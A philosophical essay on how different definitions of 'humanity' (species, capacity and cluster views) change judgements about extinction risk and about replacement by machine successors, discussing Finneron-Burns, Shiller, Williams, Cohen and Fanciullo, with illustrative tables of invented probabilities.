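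Even opponents of changing human nature often describe what they want to protect as a set of abilities. Kirsch quotes the bioethicist Leon Kass, who argues that cloning violates human dignity. Kass's account of a dignified life includes the love of beauty, the practice of moral virtue and the love of understanding. Kirsch asks why a cloned person could not have all of these as authentically as an identical twin does. Kass could answer that a good life also depends on limits and effort, and that technology would diminish it by making everything easy. That objection may not apply to cloning, since a clone might have to work as hard as anyone else.

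### A brilliant successor that feels nothing

Suppose machines far more intelligent than we are replace us. They run laboratories, write novels, hold elections and keep their promises but, like calculators, they have no conscious experience.

These machines are humanity by Bostrom's definition, because they are intelligent and come from Earth. He would see almost no value in them, but that is a judgement about what humanity has become. They would also meet Kurzweil's standard, as long as they kept extending their abilities.

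It is less clear whether they would meet Ord's condition. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that robots without feelings could still behave morally and would deserve some moral status as an unusual kind of moral agent. Their example is Klara, the robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who gives up a component she needs because she believes the Sun will then help a sick girl. Klara seems to be conscious, but a robot that wasn't might do the same. Machines without feelings would meet Ord's condition if responding to moral reasons means acting on them, but not if it means caring what happens to the girl.

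Jonas would exclude them because they are not alive. They could still do much of what he wanted from responsibility by looking after any animals that outlived us, though they would have nothing to be responsible for on a planet with no life left.

Unconscious machines could sustain some of the ideal goods more easily than others. Lavazza and Vilaça think such machines could pursue knowledge, probably better than we can, so science would continue. Art is more doubtful, because Frick's list requires someone to appreciate it as well as produce it, and a novel that nobody can enjoy has lost most of its point. Moral progress is the hardest to imagine, because a just society protects its members from suffering and humiliation, and these machines could experience neither.

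Lavazza and Vilaça think such successors would preserve part of the value of the human world. They accept that sentient beings are the main source of value, and they expect philosophers such as Guy Kahane and Peter Singer to say the machines would be valuable only as a means. In reply, they suggest that the machines might have a new kind of value, between value as a means and intrinsic value. The machines might also use their intelligence to restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us. That would be a good reason to build them, but, like our reason for keeping seeds in a vault, it rests on their usefulness to later conscious beings. It does not show that a world containing only machines would be worth anything.

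### The features Scott Alexander would want

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the American blogger Scott Alexander asks which successors to humanity he would accept, without trying to define humanity. He begins with a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander can imagine some futures in which he would side with Musk and others in which he would side with Page.

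In his optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember us fondly. They still make art, though it may be as hard for us to understand as *Ulysses* would be for a caveman, and they still argue about politics and philosophy. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips, including all records of human history. He expects something between the two and lists the features that would bring it closer to one or the other.

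The first is consciousness. Alexander says losing it forever would be a loss, "maybe a total loss". Consciousness might come with any sufficiently advanced intelligence, or it might depend on something rare. He notes that present AI systems have nothing like the brain waves associated with consciousness in humans.

He would also be more willing to accept successors who were separate individuals. A company can run millions of copies of one AI model, but the copies might work together more like a single mind than like a nation. Friendship and argument both need at least two individuals, but the other lists don't mention individuality, probably because their authors took it for granted.

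His remaining features are art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would appear in almost any intelligent machine. Even one built only to make paperclips would study physics to make more of them. But Alexander thinks music is probably a by-product of how human brains work, and that much other art comes from our desire to impress one another. A machine built for a single purpose might have neither. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a sufficiently intelligent successor will also have the other features on the list.

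Some people hope that humans will merge with AI and so keep their own traits, but he thinks this is unlikely. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster and a program together could beat a program alone. Now the human adds nothing, and he expects the same to happen elsewhere.

Alexander admits that he would still have doubts about successors with every feature on his list. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth, which we have one chance to stop. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own, but he thinks even Page would want us to fight. He reasons that people have rights to life, liberty and property regardless of species. He would therefore be most willing to accept AI successors that did not replace us by force.

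This explains why the aliens must not kill us, but it doesn't settle whether successors who took over by force could be humanity. Humans have wiped out other peoples and taken their land, and we still count the killers' grandchildren as human.

### Letting an algorithm choose

Anyone who planned to build a successor would have to choose one of these many lists. Lavazza and Vilaça imagine how people might create successors if a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change, gave them time to prepare humanoid robots as heirs. Some robots would each study a particular person and copy whatever they could detect, including voice, posture, knowledge, tastes and affections. They would also receive that person's memories as stories, images and sounds. Others might be based on average human psychology, with selected traits added.

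Every robot would share some basic traits, which Lavazza and Vilaça expect to include rationality, reluctance to harm others, and a tendency to appreciate what humans appreciate. The aim is a society like ours without its worst faults. They admit that a population as kind and submissive as Klara might not do well, because people sometimes need to be tough to live together.

There would not be enough robots for everyone, so someone would also have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to prefer the young, exclude criminals or choose people of outstanding moral character. They also suggest choosing people with the richest inner lives, perhaps artists, or old people who have been through a great deal. But they expect the robots not to be conscious, at least at first, so a robot copy of a poet might write new poems without any of the experiences she was chosen for.

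Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that the world's cultures and religions could agree on these questions by voting, especially in an emergency, so they propose an "ultimate algorithm". A machine-learning system would study human achievements and work out which traits would best express the value of life on Earth and allow the successors to survive. They know such systems can pick up prejudices from their data and designers. They want the system to be explainable, fair and reliable in new situations, and they hope the whole world would supervise it.

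They also concede that the algorithm would lack some virtues of democracy, such as respect for people's autonomy and limits on the power of those who decide. They reply that we already rely on experts for questions too complicated for a vote, and that people could vote to let the algorithm decide. A vote would make the procedure more legitimate, but it would not make a mistake easier to correct, because after our extinction no human would be left to notice it.

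The deeper difficulty is that the algorithm needs a goal before it can begin. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest training it to favour traits such as helpfulness and non-violence, so they have already chosen part of the list. An algorithm could discover that people in every country value courage, and perhaps that courage helps societies survive, but it could not learn from the same data whether courage should count for more than gentleness. If the trainers leave that open, the system will weigh the two according to whatever its data happen to contain.

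### Is intelligence a success?

Intelligence is on nearly every list, and people often justify including it by how far it has taken us. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that this record is much less impressive if we judge species by how long they last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for about 3 billion. Neither has general intelligence, the ability to deal with almost any kind of problem.

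Klotz adds that intelligence has not obviously helped animals through mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and about three-quarters of species died out, the survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. He also cites a study that found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. But birds with larger brains are less likely to die early, so a trait can help individuals while making their species more vulnerable.

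Klotz's most worrying argument is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy in nature that threatens the species that uses it. Humans built nuclear weapons within about 10,000 years of inventing agriculture. He expects that an artificial general intelligence would inherit this threat, even if its goals matched ours, because the threat comes from the power to change the world faster than one can predict the results.

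The comparison with horseshoe crabs is not quite fair, because it sets a single species against a group of related species. Klotz acknowledges that we notice the ancient lineages that survived and forget the many simple ones that didn't. Humans are the only example of general intelligence we have, and still a very young one. No species as intelligent as ours has faced a mass extinction, and Klotz accepts that such a species might be able to deflect an asteroid.

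Klotz also says that survival is not the only kind of value, and that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be worth having however long they last. His evidence does not refute the capacity view, because its supporters can value a brief civilisation above three billion years of bacteria. It matters more to those who want to pass humanity's abilities to a more intelligent successor so that those abilities last, because if Klotz is right, more intelligence could bring extinction sooner.

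He remarks that a cheetah able to think about evolution might conclude that speed was the most valuable trait. We are just as likely to favour our own strengths when we list what matters. But the cheetah would have to reason to reach its conclusion, which would give it some grounds for valuing reason too.

### Concern for humans

Finneron-Burns's more basic objection is that she doubts Bostrom, Ord and like-minded thinkers care about humans at all. They seem to care about what humans have done or could do, and if a machine could do the same things, losing *Homo sapiens* would not trouble them. Since our species will almost certainly die out eventually, she says, they should perhaps worry less about delaying its extinction and more about ensuring that science, art and flourishing continue afterwards, for example by developing conscious superintelligence. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes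 further and argues that we should arrange our own replacement.

A defender can reply that these writers are concerned with what makes humans matter. Ord, quoted by Kirsch, says he loves humanity "not because we are Homo sapiens, but because of our capacity to flourish". A doctor may likewise care about her patients because they can suffer and recover, rather than because of their species, and still care about the patients themselves. She would be horrified by a proposal to let them die and replace them with healthier people who could flourish more.

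The reply works only if the capacities are reasons to care about the beings who have them. Someone who mainly wants the capacities to continue, in whatever being has most of them, is not like the doctor. Ord's sentence fits either attitude. His fear that the push towards justice might "vanish from the world" sounds more like wanting the capacity to continue, because machines that pursued justice would keep that push in the world after every human was gone.

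## Definitions that combine several features

Finneron-Burns's definition combines human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She chose these features because they reflect what many people consider unique and valuable about humans, and because she finds the definition's implications plausible.

### The verdicts on the four cases

Any population with all four features is humanity, and losing any one of them is enough to end it.

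| Case | Human bodies | Reason | Culture | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Last Man Standing* | yes | yes | too little for progress | unlikely |
| *The Stupid Virus* | yes | no | no | possibly |
| *Hell on Earth* | yes | in some versions | in some versions | no |
| Uploads or conscious machines | no | yes | yes | yes |

Every case lacks at least one feature, so humanity has ended in all four. The verdict on *Last Man Standing* is the least certain. Finneron-Burns says such a small population is unlikely to flourish or to continue scientific and cultural progress. But the survivors might be happy, and they could still talk, sing and teach their children. If they are happy, the verdict depends on counting progress as part of culture. That is a demanding standard, because a people who lived exactly as their ancestors had for a thousand years would also fail it.

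Finneron-Burns also says that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. This does not follow from the definition alone. Someone could agree that humanity ends when the last human body dies and still think a galaxy of happy uploads would be better than an empty one. She needs a further reason, such as our kinship with other humans.

The definition has to apply to a population as a whole, since newborns can't reason and many adults are unhappy. Finneron-Burns doesn't say how many people must flourish, but in *Hell on Earth* nobody does.

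### When everyone is miserable

On Finneron-Burns's definition, the people in *Hell on Earth* would not be humanity even if they had lost only their well-being. Every life would be wretched, but they would still study the stars, argue about God and bury their dead.

She can soften this by distinguishing the extinction of humanity from the extinction of humans. The wretched people are still human beings, and a doctor would owe them the same care as before. The result is still odd, because a tyrant who made most people wretched would be committing a crime against humanity, but once everyone was wretched, there would be no humanity left to commit it against.

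Humanity would also exist again if the misery lifted, unless she says that humanity ends only when the misery is permanent. But then whether people now alive are humanity would depend on what happens later. Two worlds could be exactly alike for their first century of misery, after which one recovers and the other never does. Only the people in the first world would have been humanity during that century, though nobody living then could have told which world they were in.

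It is also hard to say how much flourishing is enough. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes one endless future in which every life is just barely not worth living, and another in which every life is just barely worth living. Between them is a series of futures, each differing from the next in one life. He uses the series to argue against the view that humanity has a value beyond the welfare of its members. Defenders of that view have to say where in the series this extra value makes survival better than extinction, and he thinks any answer would be implausible or arbitrary.

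The same series is a problem for a definition that includes flourishing. If flourishing requires only that lives be worth living, humanity is absent at one end and present at the other, so at some point a slight improvement in one life seems to bring humanity into existence. If flourishing requires more than that, the same problem arises in a series of better lives. Finneron-Burns could reply that "humanity" is vague, like "forest", and has no exact boundary. That is a good answer to the question of how many people there must be, but it is less convincing here, because the two ends of the series could contain the same number of people doing much the same things.

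Fanciullo also compares a future of endless misery with one in which humanity gradually dies out and nobody's life is cut short. He would choose extinction. He describes humanity as continuing in the miserable future, but with every life very bad. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity ends in both futures, so the definition doesn't help us choose between them. We would have to look at the lives themselves, as Fanciullo does.

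### Leaving flourishing out

These results suggest that flourishing makes humanity valuable but is not part of what humanity is, although Finneron-Burns includes it in her definition. She does so knowingly, because she thinks it is not necessarily wrong to define humanity partly by what makes it valuable.

Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) gives some support for her method. He thinks the right definition of "humanity" depends on our ethical commitments and on why we are interested in its survival. For example, people who want to conserve valuable things that already exist will naturally define humanity by mental and physical similarity to people alive today.

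But Mogensen's own project shows why the definition should not include flourishing. He wants to know whether it would be better for humanity to survive, and he takes pessimists seriously, including the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people. If humanity had to flourish in order to exist, a pessimist could not describe a future in which humanity survives and everyone is wretched, and would have to call that future extinction.

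The philosopher Will MacAskill separates survival from flourishing. According to *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, he points out in *Better Futures* (2025) that we can improve the future by making survival more likely or by making the future better if we survive. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent and an extinct future is worth nothing. Then the expected value of the future is 0.8 times its value if we survive. Removing the risk would increase the expected value by a quarter, whereas making the surviving futures twice as good would double it. We could not make this comparison if "survival" already meant flourishing.

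Dropping flourishing from the definition leaves human bodies with reason and culture. The wretched people then count as humanity again, so relieving their misery no longer revives humanity. The verdicts on the virus and on replacement by machines stay the same. In *Last Man Standing*, the verdict now depends only on whether the survivors have enough culture.

Defining humanity by reason still has a similar problem. If the virus wore off after three hundred years, the definition would imply that humanity had ended and begun again. This is less strange than in the case of misery, since nobody could have told a story or kept a promise during those three centuries. But it would be absurd to say that humanity had ended and begun again if the virus lasted only a weekend.

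The natural solution is to count abilities that people could recover, as we do when we say that a woman under anaesthetic can speak French. Humanity would then survive a curable virus but not one that permanently changed everyone's brain. Requiring only the ability to flourish in the same way would add very little, because almost any population with human bodies, reason and culture could flourish in better circumstances.

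One good argument for keeping flourishing in the definition starts from Finneron-Burns's point that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual people. If climate change threatens extinction, cutting emissions might make humanity last longer but leave people worse off, perhaps to the point of real suffering. Her definition limits such sacrifices, because a policy that made everyone miserable for the sake of humanity would destroy what it was meant to save. Without flourishing in the definition, we can say instead that humanity would survive, but that its survival wouldn't justify the suffering. That objection is just as strong, and it doesn't require us to say that the victims are no longer humanity.

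### Cluster definitions

A cluster definition requires a population to have enough of the features on a list, but not any particular one. Boyd's account of species works this way, and philosophers have tried the same approach with art. Helliwell's *AI and the Cluster Account of Art* sets out the conditions proposed by the philosopher Berys Gaut. No single property on the list is necessary. An object with all of them must be art, an object with only some may be, and an object with none cannot be.

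The philosopher Mary Anne Warren had treated persons in a similar way in 1973. Warren's *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* imagines a space traveller who meets unfamiliar beings on another planet and has to decide whether they are people or possible food. She suggests looking for five traits:

- consciousness, especially the ability to feel pain
- reasoning
- self-motivated activity
- the ability to communicate about indefinitely many topics
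- a concept of oneself

Warren thinks the first two traits may be enough by themselves to make something a person, and that the first three very probably are. She doesn't insist that any of the five is necessary, though she considers consciousness and reasoning good candidates. She is certain that a being with none of them is not a person. She calls these traits "humanity in the moral sense" and distinguishes them from belonging to the human species, which she considers neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person. She expected that self-aware robots, if anyone built them, would be people in the fullest sense.

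Other cluster definitions include ancestry as one feature among several. Peped's *Woman’s Rights* quotes the philosopher Jane English, who in 1975 described a person as a cluster of features that includes rationality, a self-concept and "being conceived by humans".

Warren and English were writing about individuals, so we have to adapt their approach to a whole population. Suppose a population counts as humanity if it has any three of Finneron-Burns's four features. Wretched people who still sing, pray and do mathematics have human bodies, reason and culture, so they are humanity on this cluster definition but not on hers. The cluster definition gives the more natural answer here, and a better one for Frick's disconnected generations, who lack only an inherited culture.

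However, flourishing machines with reason and culture also have three of the four features. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, propose a way of rewriting cluster definitions that shows what we would be accepting. They replace the cluster with a list of minimally sufficient conditions, which are combinations that are enough by themselves but would not be if we removed any part. The three-out-of-four rule produces four combinations:

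1. bodies, reason and culture
2. bodies, reason and flourishing
3. bodies, culture and flourishing
4. reason, culture and flourishing

The last combination is a version of the capacity view, and anyone who accepts it has to accept the machines. Removing it leaves three combinations that all include human bodies. That makes bodies necessary, so the definition is no longer a pure cluster.

A looser rule that required only two of Finneron-Burns's four features would have an even stranger result, because two populations could both count as humanity without sharing any of the features. The contented victims of the virus would qualify through their bodies and their flourishing, and a society of miserable machines would qualify through reason and culture. Fokt points out that a cluster account of art likewise allows two objects to be art without sharing any of the relevant properties. The three-out-of-four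 rule avoids this result, because any two populations that satisfy it must share at least two features.

A cluster definition can fit almost anyone's judgements if we carefully choose the list of features and how many of them are required. This makes it hard to refute, since a defender can respond to each counterexample by adding a feature or changing the number required. Someone who is unsure whether to accept machine successors can't use it to decide.

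### How a definition changes an estimate of risk

People who agree about what is likely to happen can still give different estimates of extinction risk if they use different definitions. The following table gives invented probabilities for five mutually exclusive outcomes over the next hundred years. In the remaining 92 per cent of cases, people carry on much as they do now.

| Outcome | Invented chance | Species definition | Capacity view | Combined definition |
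|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1% | ended | ended | ended |
| A tiny remnant survives | 2% | survives | ended | ended |
| Everyone loses reason | 0.5% | survives | ended | ended |
| Everyone lives in lasting misery | 1.5% | survives | ended | ended |
| Flourishing machines replace us | 3% | ended | survives | ended |
| **Risk that humanity ends** | | **4%** | **5%** | **8%** |

The table uses the version of the capacity view that Finneron-Burns describes before she adds human bodies. In this version, humanity consists of achievements, abilities and flourishing, so misery counts as an end of humanity. Without the flourishing requirement, the figure for the capacity view would be 3.5 per cent.

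Finneron-Burns's combined definition gives the highest figure, 8 per cent, because humanity ends under it if either the species definition or the capacity view is no longer met. This is the sum of the separate risks under those two definitions, 4 and 5 per cent, minus the 1 per cent risk that everyone dies, which both figures include. Adding a requirement to a definition can never lower the estimated risk. Without flourishing, the combined definition gives a risk of 6.5 per cent. The three-out-of-four cluster gives 3.5 per cent, provided that the miserable people keep their reason and culture and that the remnant lacks both culture and flourishing.

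These differences affect which precautions seem worthwhile. Suppose a treaty would reduce the chance of replacement by machines from 3 to 1 per cent, and people would carry on as they do now in the 2 per cent of cases where it prevented replacement. The treaty would reduce the risk from 4 to 2 per cent on the species definition and from 8 to 6 per cent on the combined definition, but would not change it on the capacity view.

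Suppose engineers could prepare flourishing machines to take over if everyone was about to die. This would reduce the risk from 5 to 4 per cent on the capacity view but would not change it on the other two definitions. Two governments that agreed on every number in the second column could therefore still fund different projects if they used different definitions.

The totals also don't show how bad each outcome would be. Under the combined definition, a world of universal misery and a world of happy machines count equally as the end of humanity. Someone who puts the risk at 8 per cent is therefore not necessarily more worried about the future than someone who puts it at 4 per cent.

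The risk also depends on the length of the period considered. The remnant counts as survival on the species definition because some members are still alive after a hundred years. If they had all died by then, the risk on that definition would be 6 per cent. Mogensen observes that the extinction of humanity and the extinction of *Homo sapiens* are more likely to coincide if we consider only the near future, because we are less likely to face hard cases. This is plausible for uploads and machine successors, which would take time to develop, but less so for small remnants, since a nuclear war could leave one next year.

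### Survival, capacity and agency

Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by estimating different outcomes separately. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, classify the possible results of an AI catastrophe by whether human beings survive, whether they keep enough civilizational capacity, and whether they keep meaningful agency, which is their influence over where civilization is going. Each can be lost permanently:

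- In human extinction, no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- In irreversible civilizational collapse, people may still be alive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization.
- In permanent disempowerment, people have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction, though they may be numerous and prosperous.

Sienicki and Sienicki count all three as existential outcomes but call only the first one extinction. By their definition, a small surviving population is not extinct, however poor its prospects. They also hold that a low chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible. Finneron-Burns says that humanity is over in *Last Man Standing* because the survivors are unlikely to flourish or make progress, but Sienicki and Sienicki would not consider that reason sufficient.

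The outcomes can overlap, so we can't just add their probabilities. People who permanently lost their reason would lose both their civilization and their influence over the future. In the invented example, adding the risk of collapse to the risk of disempowerment would count that 0.5 per cent twice. Sienicki and Sienicki instead define the total risk as the chance that at least one of the three outcomes occurs.

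Suppose machines make every important decision and can't be overruled, while human beings live long and happy lives, write poetry and study mathematics. Humanity survives by Finneron-Burns's definition, because these people have all four of her features. Sienicki and Sienicki, who are concerned with agency, would call this an existential outcome if the loss of influence was permanent and severe enough to curtail humanity's potential. This describes the loss better than saying that the poets and mathematicians are no longer humanity.

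Sienicki and Sienicki's three dimensions do not include misery. If a ruined climate made everyone miserable by destroying civilization, that would count as collapse. But a cruel world government might make people miserable while keeping factories and universities running, and some humans, its rulers, would still control the future. It is unclear whether this would count as disempowerment, because Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify how influence must be shared among people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts such futures in a separate category, suffering risks, which involve suffering on an enormous scale, and contrasts them with extinction, which ends all experience.

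Sienicki and Sienicki treat the extinction of *Homo sapiens* as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They accept that descendants or other successors might preserve those prospects, and say that anyone who allows for this would have to define continuity and revise the classification. In the invented example, the revision would affect the 3 per cent chance of replacement by flourishing machines, the largest of the five. If the lasting misery does not count as collapse or disempowerment, the total risk is 6.5 per cent when replacement counts as a loss and 3.5 per cent when the machines carry on humanity's future.

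## Does it matter who carries on what is valuable?

People could agree completely about what the flourishing machines would be like and still disagree about whether being replaced by them would be a loss. Suppose the machines are conscious, kind and happy, and their art and science are at least as good as ours. Nobody was killed; people had fewer and fewer children, and the last of them died of old age in the company of machines who were fond of them. Some philosophers would say that nothing of value had been lost, while others think it matters who has the good lives and makes the discoveries.

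### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller thinks we should aim for a future like this. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, states some of his premises openly and relies on others when he answers objections. Together they are:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, emotion, friendship and artistic insight.
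2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. Artificial creatures will get more well-being out of the same land, energy and materials than humans do.
4. Humanity can die out gradually, at no great cost to the people then alive.
5. We should make life much better for those who come after us whenever it would cost us fairly little, even if this changes who will exist.
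6. Human beings have no value that these creatures couldn't replace.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. He calls replacing ourselves the "good and decent thing" to do, but he doesn't say that anyone who has a child does wrong. In a footnote he adds that it is about as plausible that we should replace all other animals too, because life in the wild involves so much suffering.

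Shiller calls the premise about improving future lives the Future Beneficence Principle, and he defends it by comparing it with a principle most people already accept. Suppose we use up the Earth's resources for our own comfort. This would change who meets and has children, so the people who suffer from the shortage would never have existed if we had been more careful. Most of us still think using up the resources would be wrong. We therefore seem to care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller argues that if we have reason not to make the future much worse for a small gain, we also have reason to make it much better if that requires only a small sacrifice.

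Whether this principle supports replacement depends on who counts as a future generation. When people worry about resources, they are usually thinking of their own descendants. Shiller includes any beings who will live after us, even if they are made of silicon. Someone who accepted the principle only for human generations would have no reason to accept his conclusion, but would have to explain why the principle excludes other beings.

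He considers the objection that imperfection makes our lives better, since an achievement means more if we could have failed. He replies that engineers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, and that it would be very surprising if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. He answers the suggestion that we improve human beings instead by saying that starting from scratch will probably be easier, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space.

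Opponents can reject the premise about artificial minds by arguing that machines can't be conscious, or that we could never tell whether they are. Shiller finds this reasonable but warns that it leaves the moral question open, so opponents who rely on it would have no reply if the science proved them wrong. Scheffler's work casts doubt on another premise, that humans would lose little. Shiller expects the last humans to have the company of their artificial children, and a physicist might be glad to leave her unfinished theory to a machine. But a cancer researcher's work would lose its point if nobody who came later could get cancer.

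Shiller's thesis does not require that one person can make up for the death of another. McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally “Replaceable”?*, examines Peter Singer's attempt to show that persons, unlike some animals, are not replaceable in this way. Singer relied partly on a "debit view", on which an unsatisfied preference is like a debt that satisfying it only clears. McMahan argues that this view is untenable. If it were true, it would undermine Shiller's argument, because creating a contented machine would add nothing good to the world. But creating a contented human wouldn't either, so the view gives little support to anyone who wants humanity to continue.

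### Taking the human side

Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that comparison in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006, after his death. In his own summary, quoted in University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he says the critics' view involves an attempt to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

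Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains Williams's view that the universe has no point of view, so human beings are neither important nor unimportant to it. When we rescue a person before a dog, we needn't claim that people matter more absolutely, only that they matter more to us. We might cite language or culture as a further reason, but insects can do astonishing things too, and Williams suspects that we prize language partly because it is ours. He thinks that philosophers who appeal to being "rational" or "sentient" instead of "human" have no firmer basis, because these properties also matter only to beings like us.

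This puts Shiller's standard and the human one on the same footing, but gives us no reason to prefer the human one. The comparison is also doubtful in the case of suffering. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, treats the badness of suffering as a starting point for ethics, and denies that being human is good in itself in the same way. Someone who helps a creature because it is in pain is responding to something bad for the creature. It is harder to say what someone is responding to when they help a creature because it is human.

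Williams then imagines visitors from space, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He suspects that philosophers who value only rationality or well-being would have to collaborate with them. Everyone else could resist out of loyalty to the species, much as a people might defend its culture against outsiders who wanted to absorb it. He thinks the remaining question would be "Which side are you on?", as quoted in *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post on Speaking of Research, a website that defends animal experiments.

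Williams had noted that racists tend either to discriminate without saying so or to offer false justifications, for example about intelligence, whereas people who favour humans do so openly and usually give no further reason. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that a racist could do the same and treat "he's white" as a reason that needs no support. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and never claimed that the difference proved that favouring humans is acceptable. That seems right about Williams, but it doesn't answer Savulescu, because a prejudice can be open and sincere. Williams knew how much violence people have committed out of loyalty to a group, but his lecture gives no general way to tell which loyalties are acceptable, a question raised in the teaching notes.

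One plausible test of a loyalty is whether acting on it wrongs outsiders. A mother may feed her own child first, but she may not take another child's dinner. By this test, loyalty to humanity would allow us to go on having human children but not to torture conscious machines for our convenience. It would also allow us not to create the machines, since machines that never exist can't be wronged. Shiller has an answer to this last point. If we used up resources, the people who lived through the resulting shortage would have no complaint either, provided their lives were worth living and they would otherwise never have existed. If using up the resources is still wrong, an action can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular.

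Williams also points out that oppressed groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals never will. Conscious machines might also speak for themselves, and if they asked why human interests came first, "because humans matter more to us" would be a poor answer, since they could reply that machines matter more to them.

The alien case also has limited force against Shiller, because he excludes conquest. We can resist invaders who want to remove us, but in his story people decide not to have children. A loyal person would then need a reason to keep the group going, beyond the reason to defend the people already in it. Loyalty does not always supply one, since a couple who speak a dying language do not betray their people by remaining childless.

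### Wanting heirs

In *On becoming extinct*, the philosopher James Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when humanity ends. It has to end some time, and he sees no larger story that requires it to last longer. But he thinks particular people have good reasons to want successors, regardless of the interests of the species. They hope that someone will remember them and think about their work, and many want children who will carry on something they value. Lenman considers this a normal and often admirable part of life, although it can go wrong, as when people insist on having children they know will suffer terribly.

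Shiller cites Lenman's paper to support his claim that an earlier end to humanity would not be bad in itself. Lenman's point about personal reasons helps Shiller less, because it means that extinction is a loss for people who want heirs. The size of the loss depends on what they want. Machines could read a historian's books and might understand them better than her students did. They will not give a man a grandchild with his late wife's laugh, though an adoptive parent would tell him that love for a child doesn't depend on ancestry. The economist Robin Hanson goes further and regards artificial minds as our descendants.

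Reasons of this kind also apply less to the distant future. People care a great deal about their grandchildren and much less about anyone who will live in the year 4000, and Lenman's account gives them no reason to do otherwise. It can explain why each generation wants a next one, but it also implies that a generation that no longer wanted children would have nothing to regret.

### Keeping what already exists

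A different objection to replacement is that humanity is already here. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. A museum that burned a Vermeer to make room for a slightly finer painting would be making a mistake, because valuing a painting means valuing that particular painting, not just the amount of beauty in it.

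Cohen distinguished the value of a Vermeer painting from the value a thing has only for its owner, such as the old eraser he had kept since he became a lecturer and would not have exchanged for a new one. The painting gives everyone a reason to care about it, so appealing to its value is not favouritism. If humanity is more like the painting than the eraser, even a visitor from another planet would have some reason to regret our replacement.

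Frick claims that humanity has final value. As Fanciullo describes it, Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and thinks that anyone who responds properly to its value will be disposed to ensure its survival. Scheffler similarly argues in a later book that some of our reasons to continue the chain of generations do not depend on our attachment to it. Both would reject Shiller's premise that nothing valuable in us is irreplaceable. Shiller says that he can't easily see what the irreplaceable thing would be. The only candidate he mentions is our naturalness, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to prize that so highly. Cohen would answer that no special ingredient is necessary, since a museum has a reason to keep the painting it has even if another painting has all the same qualities.

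However, a Vermeer can last for centuries and a person can't, so we have to preserve the collective. Finneron-Burns pointed out that Frick moves between humans and humanity here. Her comparison with a forest, which survives only if new trees grow, helps his argument against letting humanity die out, but it is less clear that it helps against replacement. Suppose foresters replace every oak that dies with a different, healthier kind of tree. After three hundred years there are no oaks. Some visitors will say that the old forest is flourishing, and others that a new one has taken its place. Similarly, Bostrom could agree with everything Cohen says and add that intelligent machines would continue humanity as new trees continue a forest. The argument from existing value gives us a reason to keep humanity but leaves open whether the machines would be part of it.

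Preserving humanity's final value may also require very little. To the objection that we should preserve humans for the sake of diversity, as we preserve giant pandas, Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that we could in any case keep a few small human communities. Frick could not easily object that these communities are too small, because he wants humanity to last but denies that its value gives us reason to make people more numerous at any one time. A few thousand flourishing people on an island, with machines running everything else, might satisfy him. If that outcome seems terrible, it is probably because most people would never be born or because the islanders would have no say in the future, and neither of these is a loss of humanity's final value.

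### Humanity's value and the welfare of its members

Fanciullo poses a dilemma for Frick, Scheffler and anyone else who thinks humanity has a value beyond its members' welfare. He does this with his series of futures, in which lives change one at a time from barely bad to barely good.

Some simple numbers make the dilemma clearer. Let a barely good life be worth 1 and a barely bad one −1, and let humanity's survival have an additional value of H. If half the lives are good and half are bad, total welfare is zero. Changing one good life into a bad one lowers the total by 2, so after k changes it is −2k, and survival is better than extinction only if

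H > 2k

If changing one life from barely good to barely bad is enough to make survival no better than extinction, then H is at most 2, the difference in value between those two lives. Fanciullo says this is hardly what people mean by the ultimate value of humanity. If H is instead 1,000, survival remains better until 500 lives have changed. But he asks why H should be 1,000 rather than 1,200, and he thinks no answer would be justified.

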